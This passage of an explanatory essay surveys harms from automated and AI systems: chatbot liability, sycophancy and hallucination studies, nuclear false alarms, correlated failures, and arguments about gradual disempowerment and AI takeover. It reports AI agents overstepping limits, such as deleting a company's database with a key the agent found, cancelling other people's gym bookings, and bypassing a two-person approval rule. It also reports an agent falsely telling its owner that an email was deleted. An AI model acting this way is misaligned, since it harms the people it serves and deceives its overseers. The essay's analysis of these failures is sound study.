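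### A chatbot's promise about a fare

A much smaller case produced a clear ruling on who is responsible for a machine's errors. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

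In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one page of the site was accurate and another was not.

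Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. Without it, he would have had to prove what a chatbot had written to him months earlier on a website the airline controlled.

### Software agents with too much access

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, can do harm before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's false promise does harm only once someone relies on it. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups.

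The company was PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to its founder, the agent was working on a test version of the product when a login problem stopped it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The key was meant for managing web addresses, but it allowed any operation, including deletion. The volume held the live data, and the backups were stored with it.

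Raghavan and Schneier also mention an agent, reported in August, that was asked to book a place in a full gym class. It found a way to cancel other people's reservations and booked the place that opened up. The booking system evidently let someone cancel a reservation they did not hold. A person who found the same loophole would probably have understood, without being told, that using it was wrong.

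What a user can do about such a failure depends on how the agent is set up, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred both when users took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. But someone whose chatbot misbehaves can close the window, while the owner of a deleted database may learn of the deletion only afterwards. In one 2025 case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was given a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took down a service in mainland China for about 13 hours.

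Agents can also give their supervisors false reports. *AI agents aren’t going rogue, they’re just bad at following instructions* (Boran, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which someone pressed an agent to delete an e-mail. The agent had no tool for this, so it wiped its own e-mail set-up and reported that the message was gone, although it was still on the mail provider's server. An owner who read only the agent's report would have had no reason to check the server.

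### Why nobody corrected the errors

The rule for when to check a machine's answer, p × L > c, assumes that whoever pays for the check also bears the loss from an error. In Robodebt, the department would have paid for the check, but most of the loss fell on the recipients. Suppose a proper check of a debt costs the department A$50, and a false debt costs the recipient A$5,850 and the department A$20 in complaint handling. If half the debts are false, skipping the check costs the average recipient A$2,925 and the department A$10. The department saves A$40 per debt by not checking, and the recipient has to do the checking instead, with worse records. The Post Office was in a similar position while postmasters paid for Horizon's errors. Court judgments and redress schemes shifted some of the loss back to the organisations, but only after many years.

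Each case also had someone who was supposed to catch errors but was badly placed to do so. Naming a human supervisor in these conditions mostly determines whom people will blame. A postmaster answered for her branch's accounts but could not examine the software that produced them. A Tesla driver could see the road but was using a system that made it easy to stop looking. The founder of PocketOS could not have stepped in while the agent used a key he did not know it had found.

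Warnings often came from people who were not readily believed. A dishonest postmaster would also blame the computer, so one complaint is weak evidence that the computer is at fault. Independent complaints are stronger evidence together, but only if someone collects them. Many postmasters have testified that Post Office helpline staff told them nobody else was having the problem, so each knew only of their own complaint.

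### Bad managers or bad machines?

These failures could be blamed on management. A clerk with a calculator could have produced every Robodebt figure, with the same errors. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to misconfigured access rather than AI. Horizon's bugs would have done far less harm if the Post Office had investigated complaints honestly.

In Robodebt, managers chose the method and kept it, and the program did exactly what they had asked. But the program made their choice much easier to carry out. A clerk working through the files by hand would soon have come across people who had a job for half the year, and might have objected. Software could apply the same bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people without anyone checking individual cases.

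The reply that management was at fault is weaker for Horizon, where the software itself produced false figures, and weaker still for Autopilot. A driver whose attention drifts after an hour of smooth driving has no manager, and people's attention drifts in well-run organisations too. Tesla's managers did choose how closely the car would monitor drivers, so the design was partly a management decision. Blaming management helps to identify who could have prevented the harm, but the machine still contributed to it. Good managers would have to know that people stop watching reliable systems, and design for that.

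Inquiries are a poor guide to how common such failures are, because governments do not set up royal commissions on benefit systems that work or whose faults were fixed in the first month. If every large computer system attracts complaints, an inquiry into a disaster will always find that someone had complained, and hindsight will make the complaint look decisive. It is therefore more useful to ask how good the warning was than whether there was one. Any official could have tested Whiteford's objection to averaging with a single payslip, so failing to act on it is harder to excuse than missing a hint among thousands of messages.

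Collections of incidents are larger but, like Charlotin's database of court cases, cannot give a failure rate. Wang and colleagues took their cases from two public databases of reported failures. They checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 more cases that belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 cases in all. The reports also seldom recorded details such as which actions needed a person's approval, so it was often impossible to tell from them which safeguard had failed.

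An organisation can measure its error rate without waiting for a disaster by checking a random sample of the machine's decisions against independent evidence. For Robodebt, staff could have compared some debts with payslips from employers. Even if only one debt in five had been wrong, the chance of finding no wrong debts in a random sample of 30 would have been about 1 in 800.

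## Whether better systems remove these harms, and whether the harms could become catastrophic

A random sample measures the errors of the system an organisation uses today, and the supplier can reply that next year's version will make fewer. For chatbots this is often true, but it depends on the kind of error. A model that has learned more facts is less likely to make up false ones, but if its developers trained it towards a bad target, extra ability helps it reach that target.

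### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the same conversations

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested two generations of ChatGPT in the same conversations. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user with a conspiracy theory, a pseudoscientific idea or signs of mania or psychosis. Each conversation started from one of 14 opening messages and ran for 20 turns. Two research assistants checked every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

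Researchers usually test chatbots through an API, a connection that lets a program send messages directly to the model. The public uses a website or an app, where the company may add instructions and filters. Kirgis and colleagues held half of their 56 conversations through an API and half on a website, where research assistants had to copy every message by hand.

GPT-4o on the website showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, with stronger instances counting for more. But GPT-5 was only slightly more helpful, and it still flattered the user about once per reply. Both models suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of the conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as it went on, when a user who keeps building on a delusion needs that help more.

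GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. A study that used only the API would have found roughly a sixfold improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 instead of a threefold one.

The researchers also compared their API results from October 2025 with someone else's run of the same opening messages in August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, under the same model name. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both runs, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the change. Such a large change in two months suggests that a developer's choices about training and instructions matter a great deal, whatever the model's ability. The developer could also undo the improvement just as quickly.

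The audit is small, with 14 conversations for each model on each interface, and the two assistants agreed only moderately about individual replies (a correlation of 0.41). Its 20-turn conversations are also very short compared with the donated chat logs of people who reported harm. GPT-5 has since had several successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI ran this test itself and made the simulated users deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often either model fails in ordinary use.

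### Invented facts

A model can make fewer false statements because it has learned more facts, or because it declines to answer more often when it lacks them. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions, measures these separately. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 20. Of the 50 questions it did not get right, it answered 60 per cent wrongly instead of declining. Its successor answers 80 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Wrong answers have fallen from 30 to 12, but they still make up 60 per cent of the questions the model did not get right. The successor is no better at detecting the limits of its knowledge, which is the ability Falk found missing in GoogLeNet.

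Larger models make things up less often. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of long conversations on difficult subjects, hallucination rates in every domain fell from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, and again to the full GPT-5. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) shows that the size of the improvement depends on the request. Some of its prompts asked for code that theory rules out. (The classic example is a program that can tell whether any other program will ever stop.) The smallest models complied with 84 per cent of these requests and the largest with 32 per cent. When a prompt instead mentioned something plausible that did not exist, the rate fell only from 88 to 61 per cent.

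The difference makes sense if a capable model can work out that a request is impossible but has to look up whether a plausible name is real. The hardest cases were packages, pieces of ready-made code that programmers download by name. When the prompt concerned a nonexistent package supposedly from one of two popular collections, even the largest models responded as if it existed 85 per cent of the time. An attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent, and wait for programmers to install it.

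*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares this error across years. It found that between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages that five recent models mentioned did not exist. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in an earlier study, had scored 3.6 per cent in 2024. The result shows that a cheap model is not automatically safer for its users just because it is newer. It does not show what the strongest models of 2026 would do, because the five included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

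Giving a model longer to reason does not reliably reduce hallucination either. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8 per cent of questions both with reasoning switched off and at the highest setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2 to 8.1 per cent. *HalluHard* found that models which reason before answering generally did better than those which do not, but that more reasoning did not consistently help. The stronger reasoning models it tested also wrote longer and more detailed answers, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

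*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a preprint, argues that larger models have fewer gaps in their knowledge but that their errors multiply faster, because each made-up claim becomes part of the text the model continues. If this is right, tests with short answers overstate how much long answers will improve.

OpenAI reports that its latest model, Astra, made far fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when tested on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. If some of those errors were Sol's own, the comparison favours Astra, because the conversations were chosen partly for Sol's mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a fall from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent on an internal hallucination benchmark, but this seems to count false claims about the model's own abilities.

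Given these results, false statements will likely keep becoming rarer, especially on well-documented subjects. But users may catch a smaller share of those that remain, so harm can fall more slowly than the error rate.

### Agreement

Greater ability has no such steady effect on flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite early work by Perez and colleagues in which larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones. This suggested that the problem would grow, but it has not clearly done so. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 54 models from eight companies the same 60 opening messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has neither grown nor shrunk significantly since 2024.

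But they rated only each model's first reply, and flattery tends to come later. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user press eight current models over five messages, for example by repeating a request, mentioning a painful experience or claiming expertise. In 94 per cent of the failures that the automated judge cited, the model gave way after its first reply. Later replies could therefore have improved or worsened even if first replies show no trend.

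*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) also found no steady progress across three generations of Google's Gemini, which it scored for sycophancy from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Sycophancy rose sharply in the second generation and then fell, leaving the best third-generation model at 1.42, against 1.43 for a first-generation one. This evidence is weak because the judge was one of the Gemini models being tested, and the human raters who checked it included Keough and members of his family.

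*FIGS* gives better evidence about the role of ability, because Pulipaka and colleagues changed the instructions while keeping the model the same. They ran the conversations with an ordinary prompt and with one that put accuracy first. For four of the models, they also used a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. They counted a reply as cold if it ignored or distorted what the user had shared about their feelings. The table gives the share of conversations in which each of two models failed.

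| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 1.8% or less |

A few paragraphs of instructions cut Gemini's failures from 64 to 7 per cent, so the model already had the ability to hold its ground. A company that wants less flattery therefore doesn't have to wait for a more intelligent model. It does have to decide how much coldness its customers will accept, though the last row suggests that it can avoid most of that coldness. However, the researchers tuned the instructions by hand to score well on their own rules, so the same wording may do less for real users.

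The percentages are a poor guide to everyday conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of every scenario and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. This made the test harder for all eight models and unfair to the one from DeepSeek.

A company also has to consider what its users reward. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a flattering chatbot when they discussed their own quarrels. But when Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people impersonal tasks, such as choosing investments or predicting a share price, participants rated a chatbot with extra flattery as slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to use it again. Companies may already be near the level of flattery that users like, which would explain the flat trend, though that level is still well above neutral.

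Conlon and Schwardmann also found less harm than most researchers expect. Their ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but people who started on opposite sides ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the two sides to move apart. The sides probably converged because people had already thought of the arguments for their own side, while the chatbot's opposing arguments were new to them. Making the chatbot more flattering weakened this convergence but did not reverse it. However, someone deciding how to divide an investment has much less at stake than someone who believes he has discovered a law of physics, and each participant had one short conversation per decision instead of months of them.

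### Wrong targets

Making a system more capable helps least when people have given it the wrong goal. A better forecaster of medical spending would still have ranked patients by spending instead of illness. A faster computer would have raised Robodebt's false debts sooner. Highly capable agents in 2026 also went beyond their authorised scope in pursuit of test scores, as OpenAI acknowledges GPT-5.6 Sol did.

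A capable model might object to a bad target, which a spreadsheet cannot do. A current chatbot could well object to averaging people's incomes if it were asked to build Robodebt. But the Australian government heard the same objection from Peter Whiteford and continued the scheme.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Some of these harms are persistent, but none comes near a catastrophe in which a large part of humanity dies or people permanently lose control of their institutions. Falk complained that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the machines already in use. Some of those machines are used to detect nuclear missiles. Bishop denies that computers can understand anything, but argues in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that they could still threaten humanity. He fears that poorly designed autonomous weapons, set against each other, would rapidly escalate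 a dangerous situation. Nobody has observed such an escalation, but simple computers have given false warnings of nuclear attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

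The next June, a cheap chip failed in the equipment that passed NORAD's warnings to other command posts. The equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and NORAD's own sensors detected no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flare of launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction before ground radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system.

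The false signals and the military preparations are documented. There is a serious but unproven argument that war would have followed if these people had believed their screens. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide, and radar would soon have shown an empty sky. We can also infer little from the three escapes about how dangerous the alarms were. If each alarm had carried a 1 per cent chance of war, all three would pass safely 97 per cent of the time, and at 20 per cent each, about half the time.

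In the two American cases, officers had orders to check the warning against other sensors. Petrov had less information. His distrust of the system helped him, and he might have trusted it more after ten years without a false alarm. A more accurate warning system would produce fewer false alarms, but its operators would have more reason to believe each one.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it does not ensure that the person in charge will question a warning. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false alert were also in control of their aircraft. How much human control helps depends on whether the person has a second source of evidence and enough time to check it.

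### Many systems failing together

A second source is little help if it fails at the same time and in the same way as the first. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down for the day, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed this "flash crash" in a joint report that September.

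An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a target rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began to pass them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Volume had been a reasonable proxy for the availability of buyers until the market came under stress.

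An automatic five-second pause in trading at the futures exchange stopped the fall. Exchanges later cancelled trades at absurd prices, including some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The cause is still disputed. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing orders he never meant to fill, which American prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. Even if his orders did contribute, simple programs that each followed a sensible rule produced a collapse that none of their owners wanted.

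Copies of a single program can fail together more directly than different programs like those. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes grounded flights and closed doctors' surgeries.

Researchers call reliance on the same program, or on very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good candidate one time in ten. All five will reject the same good candidate one time in 100,000 if they judge independently, but one time in ten if they use the same program. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse hires overall when they all use a shared program, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method and every firm therefore has reason to adopt it. The firms lose the benefit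 of one spotting a good candidate whom another misjudged.

Buying models from different suppliers may not make their errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If every question had four options, chance alone would produce about 33 per cent. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may repeat a larger share of them. That would weaken safeguards in which one model checks another, such as the traffic lights that warned doctors about ChatGPT's diagnoses.

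Correlated errors and brief market crashes have been observed, but the case for a catastrophe rests on argument. A catastrophe would require that power grids, banks, hospitals and armies use similar models, that a situation mislead all of those models, and that nobody be left who can run the essential services by hand.

### Slow accumulation

Paul Christiano (2019), an AI safety researcher, describes a disaster without any such moment in *What Failure Looks Like*. He notes that machines are easier to train on what people can measure than on what they want. A police force can reduce reported crimes without reducing crime itself, and an adviser can make clients feel informed without informing them. People notice early failures and add new measures. As machines improve, Christiano expects them to satisfy these measures too, in ways that are increasingly hard to see through, until human judgement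 no longer steers society. In a second scenario, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake, and a war or natural disaster sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover.

Christiano's first scenario extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes from a single machine to a whole society. Particular cases are well documented, such as the health-risk program that predicted spending. But outsiders found that program's fault, and its maker helped to test a better target. Christiano has to argue that such corrections will stop working, and the evidence so far is mixed, since they have taken anywhere from days to twenty years.

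The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) calls this kind of danger an accumulative risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. It builds up as lesser harms, such as manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken a society and make one another worse, until a shock that the society could once have absorbed brings it down. A decisive risk, by contrast, is a sudden event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent machine.

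Small changes can compound quickly in this way. Suppose that in a bad crisis the power supply, the hospitals and the public's sources of news each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently. All three fail in one crisis out of 1,000. If years of neglect and distrust make each four times as likely to fail, raising each chance to 40 per cent, all three fail in 64 crises out of 1,000, which is 64 times as often.

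The numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is hard to test because nobody knows the real ones. Almost any bad news about AI could count as an early sign that it is right. A fairer test would be whether institutions now take longer to recover from comparable shocks, and whether recovery is slowest where they rely on AI the most.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific mechanism. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do nearly everything that people do, that need disappears, and an institution that keeps putting people first may lose out to one that does not. Some of these steps are much better supported than others.

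| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Observed in history, though scholars dispute how much it explains |
| AI replaces people in most work and decisions | Observed for some tasks only |
| Institutions then neglect people's interests | Argued, with partial parallels such as governments that live on oil instead of taxes |
| People cannot vote, buy or protest their way back | Argued |

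This argument depends on machines being far more capable than GoogLeNet or Horizon. The machines would not have to be hostile or outwit anyone, because people would hand over each task for a good reason of their own, usually that the machine did it more cheaply.

### What could prevent a catastrophe

The harm from simple systems is sometimes limited because people can see the errors and reverse them. The flash crash lasted minutes, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. But a visible error is corrected only if someone with the power to correct it also wants to. Horizon's errors were visible, at least to the postmasters, yet the courts went on convicting people for years. Some actions also can't be reversed. An exchange can cancel a trade, but a ballistic missile can't be recalled after launch.

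Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) defend a broader version of this reply in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it. This slow spread would leave time for laws, insurance, professional standards and habits to adapt. They also argue that a system which misreads its instructions will fail at small tasks long before anyone trusts it with large ones. For the remaining dangers, they recommend resilience measures, such as backups and competing suppliers, to keep failures from spreading far.

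The point about small tasks is strong against the idea that someone would put a blundering machine in charge of everything, but weaker against a system that does well in tests and badly in use. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also accept that AI could deepen inequality and damage democracy. Their disagreement with Kasirzadeh is therefore largely about whether institutions repair such damage faster than it builds up. History has examples of both outcomes. The answer for AI may depend on how quickly companies and governments hand over decisions to it, which they are free to do before their institutions have adapted.

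In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that human awkwardness is a safeguard against a machine that wanted to rule the world. The machine would have to work through people, who misunderstand orders, pursue their own interests and lie. For example, Uber and Lyft drivers banded together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. Elkus directs this argument at stories about a machine mastermind, but concedes that it does not refute them. The argument is less reassuring about simple systems. A mastermind would have to persuade people to cooperate, but the bomber crews needed no persuasion to act on NORAD's screens because they were following a procedure that the Air Force had written years before.

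People who fear superhuman AI have their own reason to discount these routes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would kill everyone and that people would get no second attempt. Survivors of an ordinary failure can find the fault and repair it, but a more capable adversary would foresee the repair and prevent it. On this view, monoculture and bad targets can cause disasters, but only something that resists correction threatens everybody.

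If the question is strictly about extinction, this is hard to dispute. Even a nuclear war that began with a false alarm would probably leave survivors, although it could kill hundreds of millions or more. As a claim about lasting loss of control, it is less convincing, because the people who run a system can resist correction even if the system does not. The Post Office used lawyers and prosecutors to defend Horizon for well over a decade. The postmasters won in the end because courts, journalists and Parliament did not depend on Horizon and could overrule the Post Office. The arguments from accumulation depend on whether AI could leave a society without any such outsiders, which nobody has seen happen so far.
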